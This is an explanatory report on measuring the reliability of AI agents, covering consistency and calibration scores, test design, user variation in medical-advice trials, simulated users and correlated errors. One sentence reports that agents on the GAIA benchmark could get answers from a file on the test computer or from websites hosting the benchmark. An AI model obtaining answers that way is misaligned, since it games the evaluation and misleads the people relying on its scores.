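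The researchers found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 models on the dashboard, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency in the mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
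| Consistency in the order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Tasks without a violation | 67% | 99% |

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low across all the models. Many score about 0.69. An agent would get that score if, on nearly half of the tasks, one of its five runs had a different outcome from the other four, and all five agreed on the rest. The four most accurate agents score 0.81 to 0.87, but the formula guarantees part of that score. An agent that succeeds on 80% of runs cannot score below 0.36, whereas one that succeeds on 50% can score 0.

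Agents can also be consistent because they keep failing. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that this small model from March 2024 succeeded on 20.5% of its τ-bench runs but had an outcome consistency of 0.76. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, succeeded on 60.3% and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page. Outcome consistency is therefore useful mainly for comparing agents with similar accuracy.

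Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. Consistency also varied with the type of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench, where the agent has a limited set of tools, and 0.61 on GAIA, where it can search the open web.

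Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The agent with the highest accuracy in the table had a discrimination score of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Discrimination tended to improve on τ-bench, but most models' confidence still didn't help identify the tasks they had got right. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could do this, and only modestly. With most of these models, an airline whose staff checked only the low-confidence cases would therefore miss many errors.

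The newest models also broke fewer rules. Their most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

### How small are the gains?

The main finding depends partly on how the scores are scaled. On τ-bench, success rose from 60.3% with GPT-5.2 to 79.5% with GPT-5.5, and overall reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89. Reliability gained less in absolute terms, but it nearly kept pace as a share of the gap to a perfect score, closing 42% of it compared with 48% for success. GAIA supports the main finding better, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate on it than their predecessors but no more reliable.

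The overall score also combines measures that rise by very different amounts. Between the least and the most reliable agents on the dashboard, predictability rises by 0.41, consistency by 0.10 and robustness by 0.02. Predictability rises partly because accuracy does. An agent that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its success rate, so it would improve on this measure by succeeding more often, without getting better at recognising its failures.

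The separate scores are therefore more informative than the overall one. They support the claim that models have become better calibrated and break fewer rules, but have improved less at discrimination and at repeating a result.

### Limits of the experiment

In late November 2026 the dashboard still listed the same 15 models. The newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, so buyers can't assume that the results apply to later models.

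The two benchmarks cover a small part of the work that agents do. The study also ran each benchmark with only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examines whether a ranking of agents would hold up with new tasks, new scaffolds or new benchmarks. According to its subtitle, more tasks "won't (always) fix" a leaderboard. If one model beats another only with a certain scaffold, running more tasks with that scaffold will measure the difference more precisely but won't show how the models compare with a different one.

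Some of the tests were milder than they sound. Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents handle technical faults well. But the testing code they outline in their appendix retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so at a fault rate of 20%, only about 2% of calls end in an error.

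The rewordings were not always neutral either. In one GAIA-style example in the appendix, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. If many rewordings made the task easier in this way, the test would understate how much wording matters.

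The safety scores depend on a model's judgement, and the researchers list human validation as future work. The formula that converts the judge's ratings into weights is also lenient. The judge's instructions classify the exposure of personal data as a high-severity error, scored 6 to 8 out of 10, but the formula counts scores in that range as moderate and gives them half weight.

The researchers asked the agent how confident it was only after it had finished. Its answer can help someone decide whether to check finished work, but it comes too late to stop a refund the agent has already issued. They relied on the agent's stated confidence because ordinary customers cannot see the leading models' internal probabilities, and training a separate predictor takes labelled data. A company with such data might get better warnings than the study did.

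The researchers acknowledge that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in practice, because an organisation might need a higher temperature for the best accuracy.

Errors in a benchmark can distort reliability scores as well as accuracy. When the researchers compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones, almost every agent scored better for predictability and safety on the sound tasks. Errors in the answer key had made agents look overconfident when they were confident in a correct answer. On GAIA, the team found that agents could get the answers from a file on the test computer or from websites hosting copies of the benchmark, and it blocked both before the final round of results.

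### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

In their appendix, Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that developers could concentrate on capability because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. A model that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and it can state full confidence every time and be right.

The researchers agree that this is true of a perfect model. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that new benchmarks keep getting harder as models improve. They add that two models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are.

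The comparison at equal accuracy, as with agents A and B, is convincing. The argument about harder benchmarks is weaker for an organisation that uses an agent for one fixed job, because a job such as changing airline bookings does not get harder when researchers publish a new test. As agents get close to perfect accuracy on that job, the difference between them shrinks. If both agents improved to 98% accuracy, the chance of five successes in a row would rise from 33% to 90% for A and from 80% to 98% for B.

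The difference would still matter to an organisation with many customers. At a million requests a year, a 98% success rate means 20,000 failures. That rate does not show whether the failures are misspelt names or lost bookings, or whether staff could have known which requests to check.

Rabanser and colleagues also consider the objection that reliability is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. They reply that organisations can drop or reweight measures that do not fit their purpose. This is reasonable, but it means no single reliability ranking will suit every buyer.

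### How many runs and how many tasks?

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, review how engineers' methods for other technology apply to AI. They recommend that testers work out how much of the variation in results comes from the agent and how much from the choice of tasks, and report how often all repeated runs succeed. They give no number of runs or tasks that is always enough.

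Milletarì and Kundu, who work at Microsoft, provide a formula that separates the effect of runs from that of tasks. If a tester runs each of M tasks N times, then

variance of the average = (V_between + V_within / N) / M

V_between is the variance in true success rates across tasks. V_within is the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. For a task with success rate p, the variance between runs is p(1 − p). The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

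For agent A, V_between is 0 and V_within is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For agent B, V_between is 0.16 and V_within is 0. The table shows the standard error of the 80% average under three test plans.

| Test plan | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 5 runs each | 5.7 points | 12.6 points |
| 10 tasks, 100 runs each | 1.3 points | 12.6 points |
| 180 tasks, 1 run each | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |

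Running agent B more times on the same tasks does not improve the estimate, because each run repeats a result the tester already has. The more consistent an agent is, the more the tester needs new tasks rather than more runs. With the 26 tasks of τ-bench, the standard error for an agent like B would be 7.8 points however often the researchers ran them, so a difference of a few points between two such agents would be weak evidence that one was better.

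The formula treats the tasks as a random sample of the work the agent will do. If an airline tests only simple date changes, repeating those tasks or adding similar ones will not show how the agent handles a cancelled connection.

A single run of many tasks gives a good average but cannot distinguish one agent from another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested different agent configurations repeatedly on four tasks. In 42% of configuration-task pairs, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. When the analysis included runs that fell short of a minimum standard, differences between configurations explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores, and the rest came from variation between runs of the same configuration. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, averaging five runs would raise the share explained by configuration to about 76%, and reaching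 90% would take 14 runs.

Five runs per task, as in the Princeton study, are enough to identify an agent like A but too few to measure its consistency precisely. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task should have an outcome consistency of 0, but with five runs it will score 0.20 on average, because chance often produces splits of four to one or five to none. The Princeton study defines the measure as a description of the observed runs, not an estimate of the underlying rate. That definition is fair, but readers may assume the score shows more. Five runs will also usually miss rare failures. If an agent fails on a task once in a hundred attempts, there is a 95% chance that all five runs succeed.

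Large studies have to balance these needs against cost. The plan in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) was to test ten models with two scaffolds on 396 tasks, with three runs each, for a total of 23,760 attempts. An organisation testing a single agent needs far fewer. With five runs of each of 180 tasks from its own records, or 900 attempts, it could estimate both the agent's average performance and its consistency reasonably well.

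Neither plan finds rare and severe failures efficiently, because random tests seldom produce the conditions that cause them. Pan and colleagues recommend *accelerated testing*, in which testers deliberately create difficult conditions, such as corrupted memory, failing tools or misleading text in a document. These tests show how an agent fails and whether its safeguards work, but they can't by themselves show how often it will fail in ordinary use, where such conditions are less common.

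### What a reliability claim needs

In engineering, reliability traditionally means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues start instead with behaviour that they can measure now, because they argue that nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an agent, what requests it will face or what conditions it will work in. Pan and colleagues insist that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

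The two positions are compatible because Rabanser and colleagues compare general-purpose agents, while an organisation usually knows what it will use an agent for. An airline can specify that a wrong refund counts as a failure, that its customers write in English and Spanish, and that the agent will use three specific databases. It can then apply the Princeton measures to tasks that match this description.

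Pan and colleagues add two dimensions for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory. *Recoverability* is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and how long that takes. *Governability* is whether they can audit the agent's decisions and constrain them over time. An agent that makes a wrong booking in 1% of cases may be acceptable if staff can undo the booking within minutes.

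They also warn against counting failures without recording how much the system was used. They illustrate this with self-driving cars tested on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo reported 224 cases in which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox. For an agent, the equivalent of miles might be hours of work or the number of calls to its tools. An airline that hears of ten wrong refunds needs to know how many refunds the agent handled before it can judge the agent's reliability.

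Finally, Pan and colleagues treat a test result as evidence only about the exact system tested. If the model, its instructions or its tools change, they want the organisation to record the change and repeat any tests it might affect. For example, Anthropic's change to its web-fetching tool in October 2026 would be a reason to repeat any test in which an agent had to look up a page with that tool.

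## What happens when different people use the same model?

The reliability tests in the previous section involved repeated tasks, reworded requests and broken tools, but no real people. People differ in what they tell a model, which questions they ask it and what they do with its reply. A reply that helps one person may confuse another, so the effect of variation in the model's replies depends on who receives them.

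In an invented example, a bank has a chat assistant that can give terse or detailed answers. Half the customers are experts and half are novices, and the bank assigns each customer an answer style at random. The table gives the share of customers who complete a task correctly.

| | Terse answers | Detailed answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Novices | 30% | 70% | 50% |
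| Average | 60% | 70% | 65% |

When users and answer styles vary independently, the variance of the success rate Y across the four combinations has three parts:

Var(Y) = V_user + V_model + V_interaction

V_user comes from the difference between experts and novices. Their averages lie 15 points above and below the overall average of 65%, so V_user is 0.15² = 0.0225. The averages for the two answer styles lie only 5 points from 65%, so V_model is 0.05² = 0.0025.

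V_interaction is the part that depends on the combination. If the two effects simply added, experts with terse answers would succeed 80% + 60% − 65% = 75% of the time. They succeed 90% of the time, 15 points more. The other three combinations also differ from their predicted values by 15 points, so V_interaction is 0.0225 and the total is 0.0475.

A test that varies only the model and reports the average for each answer style therefore captures 0.0025 out of 0.0475, or about a twentieth of the variation. Detailed answers would score 10 points higher in that test. They are the right choice for novices, who gain 40 points from them, but experts lose 20. If the bank tested the assistant only on its own expert staff, it would choose terse answers, and 70% of its novice customers would fail.

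The formula no longer holds if customers choose their own style. If all the experts choose terse answers and all the novices choose detailed ones, average success rises to 80% and the variance falls to 0.01. If they all make the opposite choice, average success falls to 50% and the variance is 0.04, even though the bank has the same customers and the same model.

### An experiment with medical advice

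*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026) measured how much a model's medical knowledge helps the people who consult it.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that people might face at home. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

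Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. Members of the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers counted an answer as correct if at least one of those conditions was on the doctors' list. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

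| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but participants who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models, which implies a success rate of a little under half.

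Participants who used models chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different statistically from the control group. The models averaged only 56.3% on this question by themselves, so participants had less to gain from them. Choosing the right level of care also matters more to patients than naming the illness, because they can get to a hospital in time without knowing what they have.

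Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often when the models worked alone from the full text, but in conversations with people, a relevant condition came up most often with Command R+. The margins of error for the conversations overlap, so the change in ranking may be due to chance.

### How the right answer got lost

Averaged across the three models, the share of cases with a relevant condition fell from 94.9% to about 69% during the conversation, and then to less than 34.5% in the participants' final answers. More of the drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

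Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how severe it was or how often it came. A doctor would normally ask about these details, since patients may not know which symptoms matter.

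Some replies were misleading. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, the model focused on a term in the message that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants also left out good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants' own judgement added little. Two participants seem to have treated the model as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant held back information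 to test the model's suggestions. People can therefore err both by rejecting good advice and by accepting bad advice, which is the concern behind research on automation bias.

Thirty conversations are enough to show what kinds of failure occur, but not how common each one is. They also include some successes. In a scenario about kidney stones, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

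In the researchers' most striking example of inconsistency, two participants described the subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar messages. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice, to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

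The two messages differed in meaning, so this is not quite prompt sensitivity. A sudden onset is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain, so the model was right to take it into account. But it should not have advised rest without asking about the onset, when the other symptoms were already serious. Each conversation took place only once, so random sampling may also have contributed to the difference in advice.

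### Exams and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether simpler tests would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases the model scored over 80% on the exam questions, but fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded.

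The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played the patient in 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results.

The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for level of care, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. The simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Repeating a scenario with such similar users gives little information about V_user or V_interaction.

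### Newer models and better interfaces

Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, concludes in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The experiment can't settle whether that is true of the models of late 2026, because it tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which all date from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that this would necessarily help users. Their figures support the doubt, because the models could already name a relevant condition in 95% of cases. A newer model would have to help mainly by asking better questions or giving clearer answers.

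Another objection is that the participants were acting, so it is unclear whether real patients would have done better or worse. The participants had no pain or fear, and they earned £2.25 whether or not they chose well. Real patients might try harder, or they might describe their symptoms less clearly under stress. They can also answer questions that the script does not cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when they lie down.

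Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full experiment with 2026 models. A large trial in China had nearly the same design. According to its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people worked on written cases with an AI chatbot or an ordinary internet search. The trial finished in July 2025, but the university does not appear to have published the results.

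*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tests five leading newer models without human participants. It reports that they judged urgency correctly in 70.1% of cases when the information came as an ordinary patient message, compared with 63.6% in an exam format. Informal language therefore need not be an obstacle. However, other models had drafted the messages and a doctor had reviewed them, so the test could not show what happens when a patient leaves out something important.

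In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four scripts that began with a vague message and revealed the danger later (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only afterwards mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin injection. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. In the other three, the script opened with chest pain and the models began with warning signs.

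When the researchers added an instruction to ask about urgent signs first, none of the 12 conversations began with self-care advice. But even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in reply to the vomiting patient's first message. Without it, none did. This was a small demonstration with scripted patients, and early advice is not always unsafe. Still, it shows that models much newer than those in the Oxford experiment often leave the patient to decide which facts to mention.

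Hua and colleagues also summarise a 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. In more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of sending the patient to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent if the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. Two people with the same illness could therefore get different advice because one of them mentioned what a friend or relative had said.

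Chatbots seem to diagnose more accurately when they ask users for more information. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to discuss their own symptoms with one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information. Among users who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, those four were on average 28% more accurate than the user-led version, and included the right diagnosis in their top five about three-quarters of the time. A fixed list of medical questions had no significant advantage over questions the model chose.

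All five versions used the same underlying model, so the improvement came from the design of the conversation. But Breda and colleagues scored the model's list of diagnoses, not what the user concluded from it. Their result addresses the missing information in the Oxford experiment, but does not show whether users would accept the correct suggestions.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a structured assistant with a plain chatbot built on the same model. Users felt better prepared for a doctor's appointment with the structured version, and doctors also rated its conversations more highly. But the users' and doctors' ratings did not correlate significantly, so a developer who asked only one group could not infer what the other would think.

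### How realistic are simulated users?

The poor predictions from simulated patients raise doubts about other benchmarks that simulate users. The Princeton reliability study in the previous section used τ-bench, in which a model plays the airline's customer. If the simulated customer words things differently from one run to the next, some of the variation in outcomes may come from the customer rather than the agent.

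In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people. Each task told the participant what to ask for, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three people attempted each of 165 airline and retail tasks, and the researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

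GPT-4o, one of the simulated customers, behaved quite differently from people:

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Change strategy | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Real customers tended to reveal details gradually and complain when the agent got something wrong, whereas simulated ones tended to give a full name, email address and order number at once and react politely to mistakes. Zhou and colleagues call simulation an "easy mode", in which the agent succeeded on up to 77.8% of tasks, compared with 63.6% with people.

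They scored the resemblance on each measure as

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's value and H is the human value. For polite messages, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48. They averaged such scores for four types of behaviour, then combined them with measures of how well task success and satisfaction ratings matched. The best simulated user scored 76.0 out of 100 on the combined index, while different groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

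A more capable model did not necessarily simulate a customer more realistically. GPT-5 scored 72.4, about the same as the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Four models trained specifically to imitate users did worse. The agent succeeded less often with those four than with people, but the researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions, so a low success rate does not prove that a simulated user is realistic.

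Participants' judgements of success also differed from the benchmark's. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those marked as successes. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the automatic check misses much of what customers care about. The check may still be right in some of these cases, because a customer cannot see whether the agent changed the wrong record in the database. Known errors in the benchmark's answer key could also explain some of the disagreement.

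An average can hide errors in both directions. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used GPT-4o as both agent and simulated customer, and chose 18 retail tasks spread evenly over six levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Its overall averages, 45.2% with people and 50% in the simulation, differed by only about 5 points, but the gap at each level of difficulty averaged 15.1 points.

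Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably an artefact of how the researchers chose them. They picked tasks on which all five simulated runs had failed, and some of those failures would have been bad luck. If the true success rate on a task is 20%, all five runs will still fail about a third of the time. This does not explain the overestimate on the tasks of medium difficulty.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English, but 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. The gap between dialects remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between young participants in the United States, India, Kenya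 and Nigeria were smaller and not statistically significant. The simulation matched Standard American English speakers best, so it was least informative about some of the customers the agent served worst.

The choice of simulated user also affects the result. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Many competing agents differ by less than that on a benchmark, so published scores are hard to compare unless the testers used the same simulated user.

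Developers can make simulated users more realistic, but methods that work for some tasks may not work for others. *SimulatorArena* (2025) collected 909 conversations between people and models. Giving the simulated users user profiles raised the correlation between their ratings of assistants and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics tutoring, and from 0.55 to 0.70 for document writing. Zhou and colleagues tried something similar in customer service by writing a more lifelike persona for GPT-5-mini. Some of its habits moved closer to human ones, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

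Simulated users are still useful for running many conversations cheaply under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field. If the agents rank in the same order in both tests, the simulated results are more credible. An organisation that serves a varied public would need to choose those people carefully, because a sample of young, fluent English speakers would have missed the largest gap that Seshadri and colleagues found.

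### Safety over the whole conversation

All these tests judge the agent by a result at the end of a conversation. Developers more often try to make each reply acceptable by itself. Bajcsy and Fisac argue in *Human-AI Safety* (2024) that this is not enough, because a reply's consequences depend on what the person does next, which also affects the model's next reply. They propose treating the person and the model as one *feedback loop*.

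The idea comes from control engineering, which covers the safety of aircraft and self-driving cars. A car accelerating towards stopped traffic may soon reach a point where braking can no longer prevent a crash, so a safe controller has to brake before that point. In the paper's example for a chatbot, a child asks for help preparing food and the model suggests fetching a bowl. The suggestion is harmless unless the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. A safer reply would specify a microwave-safe bowl.

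Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times. They distinguish these needs from preferences. A system can trade one preference against another, such as a shorter answer against a friendlier one, but it must never trade away a critical need.

They describe the interaction as a game in which the state of the world changes with each turn:

s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_AI, a_H)

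Here s_t is the state of the world at step t, a_AI is what the model does and a_H is what the person does. The person's beliefs and the model's record of the conversation also change at each step. A reply is safe only if the model can still prevent harm afterwards, whatever the person does within an agreed range of behaviour. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest a *safety filter* that checks each intended reply against possible continuations and changes it only as much as safety requires.

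In the headache scenario, advice to lie down in a dark room would suit many people with a migraine, but it was dangerous for the participant with bleeding around the brain. Someone who follows that advice may end the conversation without ever mentioning that the headache came on suddenly. A filter that accounted for what might happen after the response would require a question about the onset first.

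The difficult part is deciding what people might do. If the filter allows for every conceivable action, it will be too cautious to be useful, and a medical chatbot might send everybody with a headache to an emergency department. If it allows for too few, the guarantee will not cover some real users. Bajcsy and Fisac hoped that generative models could realistically predict human behaviour. The comparisons from 2026 make that less promising for now, because the simulated users shared information too readily and complained too little. The filter needs to allow for people who leave out a symptom, misunderstand the advice or stop reading halfway, even if it does not predict the typical user accurately. Developers can learn about those people by studying real conversations.

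## How do errors spread through an organisation?

In an organisation, the person who reads a model's answer usually passes something on, such as a note, a file or a decision, which can include any mistake in the answer. If many employees rely on the same model, the same mistake can also occur in many places at once. People or agents can then spread it further by copying it.

### Long chains of steps

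Suppose a city council handles each application for housing support in twenty steps, from reading the form to paying the tenant, and each step goes right 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently and nobody corrects the errors, the chance that all twenty go right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. About a third of the applications then contain at least one error, even though each step rarely fails.

Fixing errors along the way makes a large difference. If staff fix half of the errors at each step before they pass the work on, 82% of applications end up with no errors. If they fix 90%, the figure is 96%. Much of this work isn't in anyone's job description. For example, a clerk who sees that an applicant is apparently 140 years old phones to ask for the right date of birth. If the council replaces the clerk with a model, it may lose this check without realising that the clerk was doing it.

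In theory, a single check at the end can work as well as checking every step. If it catches 80% of faulty applications, 93% of all applications end up with no errors, compared with 92% if staff catch 80% of errors at every step. But a final checker who finds a mistake from step two may have to redo nearly all the work, and can't easily recall a payment that has already gone out. Early errors also become harder to recognise, because the officer who approves the payment sees only a typed figure and not the unclear handwriting it was copied from.

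The 67% chance that all twenty steps go right assumes that they fail independently. If they always failed together, all twenty would go right 98% of the time, so shared causes of error make a chain safer for a given error rate. But they increase the risk where an organisation relies on one worker to be right when another is wrong.

### The same mistake in many places

Suppose n employees each handle one case a day and each makes a mistake with probability p. Mistakes are *correlated errors* if they tend to occur together because they share a cause, such as one model that everybody consults. If r is the correlation between any two employees' mistakes, the variance of the daily number of mistakes is

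np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent employees. The term with r is there because each employee has n − 1 colleagues who may go wrong at the same time. With 100 employees and an error rate of 2%, the expected number of mistakes is always two a day, but the spread around it changes:

| Correlation r | Expected mistakes a day | Standard deviation |
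|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 14 |

If employees make mistakes independently, seven or more mistakes occur on fewer than one day in 200. If their mistakes are perfectly correlated (r = 1), nobody makes a mistake on 98% of days, and all 100 employees make one on the other 2%. An office that can correct a few mistakes a day may have no way to deal with a hundred. It may also get no warning from a ten-day pilot, because there is an 82% chance that no mistakes occur in that time.

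A model's run-to-run variation helps somewhat, because two employees who ask the same question may get different answers, which lowers r. A deterministic model would repeat any mistake to both employees.

Correlation also makes second opinions less useful. If two workers each have an error rate of p, and their errors have a correlation of r, the chance that both are wrong about a case is p² + rp(1 − p). At an error rate of 2%, that is one case in 2,500 if their errors are independent, but about one in 100 if r is 0.5. The second opinion then exposes only about half of the first worker's errors.

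An organisation that consults models from different companies can still get the same wrong answer from them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

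Some of this agreement may come from the test itself. A wrong option can be tempting to anybody, and the study did not compare the models with people. A mistake in the answer key would also make several good models appear to share an error.

More recent measurements show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

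*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts removes about 15% of the error variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and 53% if the correlation is 0.2. The comparison with humans is rough, because the human range comes from earlier research and questions with surprising outcomes push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

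Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of the 20% may have been weak candidates whom 20 careful recruiters would also have rejected, so the simulation does not show how many people the models wrongly excluded.

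All these figures describe models working alone. Employees who use these models would make less correlated errors if they often overruled the model or asked it different questions.

### Copying

Errors can also multiply after they occur. Suppose each error in a shared file, including each copy, is copied 0.5 times on average. One error then eventually leads to an average total of two, counting the original. If the average is 1.5 copies instead, the total reaches about 21 after five rounds of copying. Removing errors from the file quickly can therefore matter more than preventing the first one.

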